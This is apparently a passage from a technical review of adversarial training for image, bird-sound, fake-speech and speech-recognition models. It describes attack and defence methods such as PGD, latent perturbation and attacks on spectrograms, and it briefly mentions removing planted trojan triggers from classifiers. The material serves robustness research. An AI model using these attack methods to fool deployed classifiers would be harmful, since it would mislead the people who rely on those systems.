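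Each training step first shifts every image to a random point within the budget, because the distance has no useful gradient at the clean images. It then computes the matching T, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the distance, and clips the result to the budget. Finally, it updates the weights with cross-entropy on the changed images, using smoothed labels that give the correct class only about half the probability and spread the rest over the other classes.

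Zhang and Wang trained with feature scattering for 200 passes through the data, using one attack step per batch. Their PGD baseline used 100 passes and seven attack steps per batch. Counting one gradient computation per attack step and one per weight update, feature scattering requires 400 gradient computations per batch over the whole of training, compared with 800 for PGD. It therefore needs roughly half as much gradient computation, plus the time to compute the matching.

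On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Zhang and Wang reported 90.0% clean accuracy and 70.5% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for the baseline. Their strongest attack, 100 steps on a loss that compares class scores directly, reduced accuracy to 60.6%. A year later, Croce and Hein reduced it to 36.64% with AutoAttack, well below the figure for ordinary adversarial training. Their PGD variant on cross-entropy left accuracy at 64.42%. Random search, which uses no gradients, reduced it further, to 59.12%, which is a sign of gradient masking. Zhang and Wang had checked for masking with adversarial examples computed on other networks, but those attacks were too weak to reveal it.

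Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained in *Imbalanced Gradients* why standard attacks had failed. An attack can succeed by raising a wrong class's score or by lowering the correct one, and most attacks follow the gradient of the difference between them. Suppose moving an input right lowers the correct score quickly but never enough to change the class, while moving it left raises the wrong score slowly and eventually changes the class. The combined gradient points right, so the attack fails. Against feature scattering, an attack that only raised the highest wrong score worked better than one that used both scores. Ma and colleagues identified label smoothing as a major cause of such imbalances.

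Zhang and Wang concluded from their ablations that feature scattering was the main source of robustness. With the other settings unchanged, replacing it with a label-based attack lowered accuracy under PGD from 70.5% to 56.0%, and matching each image only to itself lowered accuracy to 57.5%. But these comparisons used the attacks that had made the full method look more robust than it was, so they cannot separate real robustness from masking.

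Adversarial contrastive learning also moves embeddings by changing the input. Contrastive learning usually takes two altered views of one image, such as different crops, and trains the network to give them similar embeddings. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the adversarial version, which first perturbs the input to make the two views' embeddings as different as possible, then trains the network to make them similar again. It needs no class labels. A supervised variant uses PGD to push embeddings of the same class apart before training pulls them back together. If the attack takes as many steps as ordinary PGD training, the method saves no time, because every step runs through the encoder.

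### Perturbing activations directly

A network can be split at any hidden layer into a lower part h, which turns the image into activations, and an upper part g, which turns the activations into class scores. Direct latent perturbation attacks only g:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_h} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The formula is the same as in adversarial training, except that δ perturbs latent activations instead of pixels, and the budget ε_h limits its size.

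Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that networks trained with PGD on images remained easy to attack at their hidden layers. They used latent perturbation to fine-tune such networks. Each step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the images and compute the loss on the attacked images.
2. Set the latent budget in proportion to the average shift that adversarial images cause at the chosen layer.
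3. Run PGD on the clean images' activations within that budget and compute a second loss.
4. Update the weights using a weighted sum of the two losses.

The second attack passes only through the upper part of the network, so with equal numbers of steps, fine-tuning takes at most about twice as much computation per batch as PGD training. After just two passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 53.04%, against 46.19% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 87.80% against 87.27%. With random noise in the activations, accuracy under attack was only 46.41%, so the direction of the perturbation matters. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the method raised accuracy under the same attack from 16.04% to 20.11%, but clean accuracy fell by about two points.

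AutoAttack later reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 49.12%, still five points above the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, so most of the improvement was real. But Croce and Hein also tested a larger network that Rice and colleagues (2020) had trained with plain PGD, stopping before it overfitted. It reached 53.42% without any latent perturbation.

Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, wanted to make adversarial training cheaper. Training with the single-step attack FGSM is fast but can suddenly lose all robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Their method computes one gradient of the loss and uses it to perturb the image and two hidden layers at once:

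$$\delta_k = \eta_k \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k} L\big)$$

Here h_k is the activation at layer k, with the image as layer 0, and η_k is the size of the perturbation. Backpropagating to the image already produces the gradients at the hidden layers, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. A second forward pass adds all the perturbations and gives the loss used to train the network.

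For small perturbations, this has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L + \sum_k \eta_k\,\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|_1$$

The penalty appears because multiplying each gradient entry by its sign gives its absolute value. It favours networks whose loss changes little when their activations change. Park and Lee argue that it also makes the loss closer to linear near each image, and a single gradient step is reliable only where the loss is nearly linear.

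| CIFAR-10 training method (Park and Lee) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 minutes |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 minutes |
| FGSM with latent perturbation | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 minutes |

Latent perturbation prevented the collapse and took 27% as long as PGD training, but robustness was four points lower. Its effect depended on depth. When Park and Lee perturbed two deeper layers along with the image, instead of two early ones, robust accuracy fell to 0.00%. Kumari and colleagues, by contrast, had found that results improved with depth until the last few layers. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Kumari and colleagues started from a robust network and measured how far each layer moved under attack, while Park and Lee used a budget of 8/255 at every layer.

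Later work used latent perturbations to defend against attacks not included in training. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier with PGD applied either to the image or to a late hidden layer, then tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. Every model with one of the best available trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy came from latent training. Most models trained on image perturbations became more vulnerable to the new attacks than before fine-tuning. Latent training was also much better at removing trojans (hidden triggers planted during earlier training) when the trigger was a patch stuck onto the image, but it had almost no advantage when the trigger was a natural feature of the picture.

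### Impossible shifts and missed attacks

An image attack produces only activations that some image can cause. A latent attack has no such restriction, as a very small encoder shows. It takes a single number x and outputs the pair (x, 2x). If an attacker may change x by at most 0.1, the embedding can move only along a line, by at most 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. These possible shifts form a segment of half-length

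$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.224$$

A latent perturbation budget of 0.224 covers the whole segment, but it also allows shifts in every other direction, such as (−0.2, 0.1), which has length 0.224. No change to x can produce this shift, because changing x always moves the second coordinate twice as far as the first and in the same direction.

Two possible final layers each turn an embedding (a, b) into a score and choose a class by its sign. The first computes −a + b, and the second computes 0.2a + 0.4b. For every real input, both give a score of x, so they make the same decisions and are equally robust. At x = 0.2, an attacker who changes x can lower either score only to 0.1, which does not change the class. A latent attack of size 0.224 also lowers the second score to 0.1, but it lowers the first to −0.12. Latent training would therefore penalise the first layer for a weakness that no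 attacker can exploit. In a large network, removing such weaknesses can use up capacity and lower clean accuracy without making any real input safer.

A small latent budget causes the opposite problem. Suppose the latent budget is 0.1, the same as the input budget. An attacker can still move the embedding by 0.224, more than twice as far as any latent perturbation used in training. At x = 0.07, the largest latent perturbation lowers the second layer's score only to 0.025, so the input looks safe. But changing x by −0.1 lowers the score to −0.03 and changes the class.

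A single latent budget can be too large in some directions and too small in others. Suppose an encoder multiplies one input by 10 and leaves another unchanged. Changes of up to 0.1 in each input then move the first latent coordinate by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.1. If the budget has the same radius in every direction and is large enough for the first coordinate, it allows shifts in the second that are ten times too large.

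Park and Lee's uniform budget can run into these problems because layers can differ in scale, although they report that it worked well enough without separate tuning. Kumari and colleagues measured the shifts that real attacks cause, which gives a more sensible scale. But an average shift underestimates the attacks that move activations furthest, and it does not show which directions are possible.

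Casper and colleagues tried a distance that adjusts for the different scales of individual neurons, but saw no clear difference in their results. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range observed in the batch, which removes extreme values but can leave impossible combinations. In the small encoder, for example, if x ranges from −1 to 1 in the batch, clipping does not change the impossible shift of (−0.2, 0.1) from the origin.

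They nevertheless see a benefit in training on activations that no image can produce, because they wanted to prepare for failures that developers had not found. A latent perturbation may resemble the effect of an unfamiliar attack even if no image reproduces it exactly. Their ImageNet results make this plausible, but such training does not establish robustness to pixel changes within any particular limit.

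An image generator turns vectors in its latent space into images. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) searched such spaces for changes that fooled classifiers. Classifiers that better resisted these changes tended to be more accurate on clean images, but not more robust to ordinary pixel attacks. Latent robustness measured in a generator therefore does not show that a classifier resists small pixel changes.

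### Distance losses on attacked embeddings

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, observed that PGD moves an image's embedding towards the wrong class, often into the midst of that class's clean images. They added a triplet loss to push it back:

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\big(0,\; D(x'_a, x_p) - D(x'_a, x_n) + m\big)$$

The anchor x′_a is an attacked image, the positive x_p is a clean image of the same class, and the negative x_n is a clean image of another class. The distance D between two embeddings is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The loss is zero when the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin m.

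Suppose that an attacked embedding, the anchor, lies at 45° to both the positive and the negative. Both cosine distances are 0.29, so with a margin of 0.1 the loss is 0.1. If the negative were at 90° to the anchor instead, its distance would be 1 and the loss would be zero. The triplet would then contribute no gradient, so the choice of negative matters.

Training starts with an ordinary PGD attack on the classification loss. It then selects a random positive and the closest negative in a batch of clean images, and updates the network with the sum of cross-entropy on the attacked image, the triplet loss and a small penalty on the length of the embeddings. On CIFAR-10, this gave 50.03% accuracy under PGD with 20 random starts, compared with 45.21% for adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 86.21%. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain was only 1.2 points, and clean accuracy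 fell by almost four.

Choosing negatives at random removed nearly all of the CIFAR-10 gain, leaving accuracy at 45.55%. But finding close negatives slows training. One step took 1.8 seconds with a random negative, 2.7 seconds with a search through 500 images and 6.0 seconds with a search through 2,000. The largest search did not improve robustness, probably because extremely hard negatives make training less effective. Triplet training does this search in addition to PGD, so unlike feature scattering and Park and Lee's method, it saves no time.

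AutoAttack reduced the result to 47.41%, leaving a gain of 3.4 points over adversarial training alone.

| CIFAR-10 model, budget 8/255 | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang) | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Latent fine-tuning (Kumari and colleagues) | 53.04% | 49.12% |
| Triplet loss (Mao and colleagues) | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

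The method with the highest reported accuracy came last. All four results are now mainly of historical interest because the best model in Bunzel's comparison is far more robust.

Two other papers used triplet losses. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) made the attacked image the anchor, as Mao and colleagues did, and proposed adding the loss to existing defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) used a clean anchor and an attacked positive. Mao and colleagues had also tried this arrangement and found it slightly less robust on CIFAR-10, at 49.15%. The 2022 paper added a second triplet loss against invariance attacks, which change what an image shows without changing the model's answer.

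### What each procedure needs from the data

| Procedure | Where the attack needs a gradient | What the budget limits | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | At the input | Change to the input | Class labels for the weight update, but not for the attack |
| Adversarial contrastive learning | At the input | Change to the input | Two views that share the same content |
| Latent perturbation alone | At a hidden layer | Change to activations | Labels or another training target, and a suitable latent budget |
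| Triplet training | At the input | Change to the input | Labels for the attack, and close examples from other classes |

Only latent perturbation can work without a gradient at the input, which makes it attractive for language models, whose inputs are discrete pieces of text. The versions by Kumari and colleagues and by Park and Lee also attack the image, so they would need changes to work on text. The other procedures suit continuous inputs such as sound, if one can define a small change that preserves the meaning. Heinrich and colleagues preferred input attacks for bird recordings because they reflect practical conditions better than direct changes to embeddings.

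The triplet loss depends only on whether two inputs belong together, so it doesn't require a fixed list of classes. Mao and colleagues still needed such a list because both their attack and their main loss used a classifier. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) removed that requirement by perturbing one member of a pair or triplet to raise the distance loss directly, then training on the result. This approach could therefore apply to tasks such as face recognition, where a system is used on people who were absent from its training data.

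## Sound classification from spectrograms

Most sound classifiers work on spectrograms, which are grids showing how much energy each frequency carries at each moment. Software computes the spectrogram from the recording's waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings, and a network designed for photographs can then classify it. Image defences carry over almost unchanged because the values in the grid are continuous and backpropagation can compute gradients for them, but the change in sound that corresponds to a small change in the grid may not be small.

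### From waveform to spectrogram

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *AudioProtoPNet*, built a bird-sound classifier that converts each five-second clip as follows:

1. Sample the sound 32,000 times a second, which gives 160,000 numbers.
2. Cut the samples into overlapping windows of 2,048 (64 milliseconds), each starting 256 samples after the previous one. This gives about 625 windows.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to each window to find the strength of 1,025 evenly spaced frequencies. Discard the phase, which records where each wave is in its cycle.
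4. Group the frequencies into 256 bands on the Mel scale, which roughly follows human hearing, with narrow bands at low pitches and wide ones at high pitches.
5. Take the logarithm of each band's energy, subtract the training set's mean (−13.369) and divide by its standard deviation (13.162).

The result is a standardised log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of 256 by about 625 values. The classifier passes it to ConvNeXt, an image network already trained on ImageNet photographs.

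Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, reused image networks just as directly. They resized spectrograms of everyday noises, such as sirens and dog barks, to 128 × 128 and replaced only the first and last layers of each network. They compared three kinds of spectrogram:

- short-time Fourier spectrograms, which stop after step 3
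- a more compressed form based on Mel bands, known as MFCC
- wavelet spectrograms, which replace the Fourier transform's sine waves with short pulses

On UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 street sounds in ten classes, the best accuracy was 92.23% with Fourier spectrograms, 71.25% with MFCC and 94.70% with wavelets.

Standard image attacks, including FGSM, fooled all of these networks, with fooling scores above 0.91 out of 1 on UrbanSound8K. These scores are weak evidence of how well the networks resist perturbations of limited size, because Esmaeilpour and colleagues set no upper limit on the perturbation for some of the attacks. At the most accurate settings, the most computationally intensive attack needed 4,684 gradient computations per batch against wavelets, compared with 3,342 against Fourier spectrograms and 2,791 against MFCC.

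### What a spectrogram budget measures

Heinrich and colleagues later applied adversarial training to their bird-sound classifier, using an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1 on the standardised grid. One unit on that grid is one standard deviation, or 13.162 on the original logarithmic scale, so an attacker can change each cell by up to 0.1 × 13.162 ≈ 1.3 on that scale. If the scale is in decibels, as its values suggest, this raises a cell's energy by up to 35% or lowers it by up to 26%.

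This budget differs from a pixel budget in two ways. First, it limits ratios, so the same ε allows a large absolute change where the recording is loud and a tiny one where it is nearly silent. Second, it assigns the same norm to very different changes. Raising every cell by 0.1 turns up the volume slightly, while raising some cells and lowering their neighbours by 0.1 changes the texture of the sound.

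Third, the altered grid may not match any sound. Each sample of the waveform falls within eight overlapping windows, so changing the sound at one moment affects several neighbouring columns. An attack on the spectrogram, however, changes every cell independently. It resembles a latent perturbation, which can produce activations that no real input produces.

Researchers often attack the spectrogram rather than the waveform because this seems to take less computation. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that five seconds of medium-quality audio contain 110,250 values, which makes optimisation slow. Size alone is a weak reason to prefer the spectrogram, though, because the log-Mel grid for a five-second bird clip has about 160,000 values, as many as the waveform.

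Attacks on the waveform itself can be fragile. When Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked networks that take raw audio, performance fell by 30% on average, but multiplying the attacked waveform by a small random number restored the correct label. The attacks had not been designed to survive rescaling, so this result does not show that rescaling is a dependable defence.

### Turning an attacked spectrogram back into sound

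An attacker who can only play or upload a recording has to turn the altered spectrogram back into a waveform. This conversion is only approximate because the spectrogram lacks the phase, although Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) treat it as straightforward.

In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) tested the conversion from spectrograms to audio on 1,000 music clips in ten genres. They trained one network on spectrograms and another on raw waveforms. They then attacked the first network's spectrograms, converted the results to audio and fed them to the second network, which the attack had not used. For Fourier spectrograms, they kept the original phase and restored it during conversion.

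| Input | Spectrogram network | Waveform network | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.64% | 77.99% | – |
| Converted to a spectrogram and back, no attack | – | 78.29% | over 90 dB |
| FGSM | 16.76% | 27.91% | 14.62 dB |
| Repeated FGSM steps | 9.89% | 33.35% | 20.19 dB |

The conversion itself did no harm, and the attacks also fooled the waveform network. Attacks that took repeated steps fooled the spectrogram network more often but the waveform network less often, perhaps because they added quieter noise. Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise of the same loudness, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the adversarial pattern rather than from noise alone.

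The researchers set the threshold for an inaudible change at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, where the noise has a tenth of the signal's amplitude. Four people then listened to pairs of original and attacked clips on desktop speakers. On average, they noticed a difference in every pair, which most of them described as slight background noise. The test was very small, but it suggests that a perturbation invisible in the spectrogram can be audible in the recording.

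Mel spectrograms were harder to convert back to audio because the missing phase had to be estimated. Even without an attack, the signal-to-noise ratio was only 8.71 dB, so Koerich and colleagues did not test attacks on Mel spectrograms against the waveform network. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this loss to defend speech recognition by converting incoming audio to a Mel spectrogram and back, which disrupts adversarial perturbations. An attack designed to survive the conversion could not easily do so without adding clearly audible noise.

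These results matter for the bird-sound experiments, in which Heinrich and colleagues attacked log-Mel spectrograms without converting them back into audio. The scores therefore apply to an attacker who can change the network's input directly, not to one who plays a sound near a microphone.

### A prototype model for bird calls

AudioProtoPNet replaces ConvNeXt's final layer with prototypes. ConvNeXt reduces the spectrogram to a map of 8 × 19 positions, each holding an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Each position corresponds to a patch of the spectrogram about a quarter of a second long. Every species has several prototypes, and each prototype p is compared with the embedding z at every position, keeping only the best match:

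$$s(p, z) = \max_{h,w}\; \cos\big(p,\, z_{h,w}\big)$$

The score for a species is a weighted sum of its prototypes' best matches plus a constant that starts at −2. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, which is 12% when there is no match and the constant is at its starting value. The weights cannot be negative, so a match with one of a species' prototypes can only raise that species' probability.

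Adv-DPNP, the image defence, pulls the embedding of a whole picture towards a single point for its class. AudioProtoPNet compares its prototypes with parts of a spectrogram, which suits recordings where a bird calls for half a second amid wind and other species. Its loss pushes prototypes of the same species towards right angles to each other, so that they can represent different songs and calls, but it has no term that pulls embeddings towards prototypes or pushes different species apart.

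Heinrich and colleagues designed the model to be interpretable. An ornithologist can look at or listen to the training clips closest to each prototype. The 2024 version learned from 6,800 hours of recordings covering 9,734 species. It performed slightly better with five prototypes per species than with one, but ten or twenty gave almost no further gain.

### Training when several birds call at once

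Heinrich and colleagues ran their adversarial experiments on BirdSet, a collection of bird recordings in which the training and test clips differ as they would in practical use. The training clips were recorded by people pointing a microphone at a particular bird, while the test clips come from unattended recorders at seven sites or regions, including the Amazon and Hawaii, and may contain several species at once or none. Each test set covers between 21 and 132 species, and they trained a separate model for each test set.

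The model gives each species its own yes-or-no probability, unlike an image classifier, whose probabilities add up to one, so that raising one class lowers the others. Most answers are "no", so much of an ordinary loss would come from absent species that the model already rejects. Heinrich and colleagues used an asymmetric loss, which gives little weight to these easy cases and more to species that are present or wrongly detected.

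They used the same loss to adapt TRADES, the method that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. They also perturbed the network's weights during training:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_j\| \le \gamma\|\theta_j\|} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),\, f_{\theta+v}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here v is the change to the weights, θ_j and v_j are the parts of θ and v in layer j, and γ = 0.005 limits the length of v_j to 0.5% of the length of θ_j. The two terms are those of TRADES, and they count equally because λ = 1. Perturbing the weights favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and these tend to keep more of their robustness on new data.

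The two training methods differ only in how they choose δ. Output-space training raises the classification loss. Embedding-space training raises the average cosine distance between the clean map z and the attacked map z′:

$$D_{\text{avg}}(z, z') = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\Big(1 - \max\big(0, \cos(z_{h,w}, z'_{h,w})\big)\Big)$$

H and W are the map's height and width. This belongs to the family of methods that move the embedding by changing the input.

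Both methods use a single FGSM step to save time. This is a problem for the embedding-space version because, as in feature scattering, the distance has no useful gradient at the clean input. Heinrich and colleagues add slight random noise to the weights before computing the attack, rather than starting from a random point, and compare the resulting map with the clean map from the original weights. The two maps differ slightly from the start, which provides a gradient. But the direction of the step depends on the random noise, so the attack may be weaker than the output-space step.

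### Results under attack

Heinrich and colleagues measured performance by class mean average precision (cmAP). For each species, the model ranks all the clips by how likely they are to contain that bird. At each clip that does contain it, precision is the share of clips up to that point in the ranking that contain the bird. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a species occurs in two clips and the model ranks them first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. cmAP is the mean of average precision over all species.

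The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares cmAP before and after an attack:

$$\text{PRS} = \min\Big(1,\; \exp\Big(1 - \frac{\text{cmAP}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{cmAP}_{\text{attacked}}}\Big)\Big)$$

PRS is 1 if the attack does no damage, 0.37 if cmAP halves, and 0.14 if cmAP falls to a third of its original value, so it is not the fraction of performance that remains.

The table gives averages over the seven test sets. The attacks used ten steps of PGD from one random starting point, and both forms of adversarial training used ε = 0.1.

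| Model and training | Clean cmAP | PRS, embedding-space attack, ε = 0.05 | PRS, output-space attack, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding-space | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt, output-space | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding-space | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output-space | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

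Under the embedding-space attack, AudioProtoPNet kept less than a fifth of its clean cmAP with ordinary training and nearly two thirds with output-space training. Surprisingly, training against embedding-space attacks protected the model from them less well than output-space training did, perhaps partly because it used a weaker training step.

The score of 0.56 still does not make the model robust, because an attacker would choose the output-space attack, which reduced every model's PRS to below 0.01 at the same ε = 0.05. Even at ε = 0.01, a tenth of the training budget, the best model kept only about a third of its clean cmAP. On a decibel scale, a perturbation of ε = 0.01 changes the energy in each cell by about 3%.

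Single-step training is a likely cause, since it can leave image networks with no robustness to PGD, but Heinrich and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a multi-step attack. Stronger attacks might lower the scores further, since ten steps from a single start is weak by the standards of image research.

With ordinary training, AudioProtoPNet and ConvNeXt were about equally fragile, so prototypes alone gave no protection. After output-space training, AudioProtoPNet did much better than ConvNeXt against embedding-space attacks but only slightly better against output-space attacks. This may be because ConvNeXt averages the embedding map over all positions, while AudioProtoPNet needs only one good match per prototype. An attack that maximises the average distance can leave a few positions almost intact, and AudioProtoPNet can still use them.

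Heinrich and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could make a recording appear to match a randomly chosen prototype, which would corrupt the model's explanation of its decision. This targeted attack reduces D_min, the smallest cosine distance between the target prototype t and any position on the map. The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) measures how far the attack gets:

$$\text{DRS} = \min\Big(1,\; \exp\Big(1 - \frac{D_{\min}(z, t)}{D_{\min}(z', t)}\Big)\Big)$$

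If the attack halves the distance, DRS is 0.37. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is high only when both are:

$$\text{TARS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{PRS} \cdot \text{DRS}}{\text{PRS} + \text{DRS}}$$

| AudioProtoPNet under targeted attack, ε = 0.1 | PRS | DRS | TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Embedding-space training | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
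| Output-space training | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The prototypes were fairly stable even with ordinary training, where a DRS of 0.74 means the attack reduced the distance to the target by about a quarter. Most of the rise in TARS, from 0.27 to 0.65, therefore comes from better classification under attack, and only a small part comes from more stable prototypes.

### Why clean performance rose

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images. On BirdSet, however, it raised AudioProtoPNet's average cmAP on clean data from 0.38 to 0.42 with output-space training and to 0.41 with embedding-space training.

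Heinrich and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference between the training and test recordings. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, so a network can gain accuracy from small details that also occur in the test set. A detail that helps with close-up bird recordings may be missing from distant, noisy ones. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on such fragile details.

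The pattern across test sets partly supports this explanation. With output-space training, AudioProtoPNet improved most on recordings from the Amazon and from Sapsucker Woods in the north-eastern United States, gaining 0.07 on each. The Amazon set had the largest measured difference from the model's training data. Across the seven sets, the rank correlation between this difference and the gain was 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.79 with only seven sets.

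An earlier experiment without such a difference had the opposite result. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six image networks on spectrograms of everyday sounds, with training and test clips from the same collections. Adversarial training with FGSM lowered clean accuracy in every case, by between 7 and 29 percentage points. Attackers also needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large, but attacks without a size limit still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

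But the two experiments also used different losses. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues trained only on attacked spectrograms, while the loss for the bird-sound models always included a term for clean ones. So the difference in recordings may not fully explain the opposite results.

Results from the budget search on BirdSet's validation set suggest another possible cause, because most of the gain in clean cmAP appeared when the spectrograms had hardly changed. AudioProtoPNet scored 0.49 with ordinary training, 0.56 with output-space training at ε = 0.001, and 0.59 at ε = 0.1, a budget a hundred times larger. ConvNeXt scored 0.47 with ordinary training and 0.54 with embedding-space training at both budgets.

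Weight perturbation could account for much of this, since its limit did not depend on ε and the ordinarily trained models did not use it. Heinrich and colleagues did not test it on its own, so their results show that the whole training procedure helps, but not that adversarial spectrograms are the reason.

They used one backbone, ConvNeXt, and one kind of sound, and they caution that the benefits may not carry over to tasks such as detecting machinery faults. The extra steps also make training slower.

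### Prototypes for detecting fake speech

Fake-speech detectors face a similar gap between training and use, because new speech generators keep appearing. *Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection via Latent Space Refinement and Augmentation* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents genuine speech with one prototype and fake speech with several, since different generators leave different traces. As in the image method of Khan and colleagues, an embedding needs to lie near only one of its class's prototypes. Another loss keeps the fake-speech prototypes apart.

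Huang and colleagues also created extra training examples by altering the embeddings of fake speech directly. They added random noise, rescaled embeddings, blended pairs, moved embeddings slightly towards the genuine prototype, or pushed them further from their nearest fake prototype. The last of these worked best on its own:

$$\hat z = z + \lambda\Big(z - \frac{\|z\|}{\|c\|}\,c\Big)$$

Here c is the nearest fake-speech prototype, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.1.

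The detector was trained on speech from six generation methods and tested on four datasets, one of which contains recordings from real-world conditions. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

| Training method | Error rate, real-world recordings | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 8.09% | 3.94% |
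| With prototypes | 6.58% | 3.03% |
| With prototypes and altered embeddings | 5.92% | 2.42% |

These experiments test whether a detector generalises to unfamiliar generators of fake speech, not whether it withstands someone who alters a recording to fool it. Researchers in this field call each generation method an "attack", but the experiments contain no adversarial perturbations. The changes to the embeddings are not adversarial either, since none of them follows the gradient of the loss.

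## Speech recognition and speaker recognition

A bird classifier or a fake-speech detector chooses among classes that its designers listed in advance. A speech recogniser transcribes whatever someone says, so its designers cannot give every possible transcript a prototype. Speaker recognition, which identifies the person talking, is closer to image classification because each voice can have its own place in the latent space.

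### A sentence has no class centre

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on voice systems, describes how a typical speech recogniser works. A network receives spectral features for overlapping frames of audio, usually 20 milliseconds long, and gives every character a probability at every frame. Each sound in "lock" lasts several frames, so the most likely characters might be "lloo-cckk", which a decoder must turn into a word.

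The training data contains the transcript but usually not the moment at which each character occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, gets round this by adding a blank symbol and summing over every possible timing:

$$L_{\text{CTC}}(x, y) = -\log \sum_{\pi:\,B(\pi)=y}\;\prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$$

π is a string with one symbol per frame, p_t is the network's probability at frame t, and B merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Suppose a recording has two frames, the transcript is "a", and in both frames the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank, written "-", a probability of 0.4. The strings "aa", "a-" and "-a" all reduce to "a". Their probabilities, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, add up to 0.84, so the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17.

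Encoder-decoder recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper use a different loss. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of embeddings, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a character or a piece of a word) at a time, taking into account what it has already written:

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Both losses have a gradient with respect to the waveform, so adversarial training can use either in place of the usual classification loss. The final search for the best transcript is not differentiable, but an attack can use the probabilities that the search takes as input.

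Prototypes are harder to adapt to speech recognition. Twenty-six letters and a space can form about 206 trillion ten-character strings. Most sentences occur once in the training data or not at all, so they form no cluster whose centre could serve as a prototype. Two recordings of the same sentence also produce embedding sequences of different lengths, which must be aligned before the distance between them can be measured. If every sentence were a separate class, transcribing "lock" as "clock" would count as just as large an error as transcribing it as "open".

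Researchers measure speech recognition errors by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser transcribes "then good bye said the rats" with "raps" in place of "rats", the rate is one in six, or 17%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. An untargeted attack is meant to raise this rate, while a targeted attack is meant to make the recogniser output a particular sentence.

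### Training on perturbed phonemes

A language has only a few dozen phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, and each recurs often. This makes them a more promising unit than whole sentences for a defence that works in latent space.

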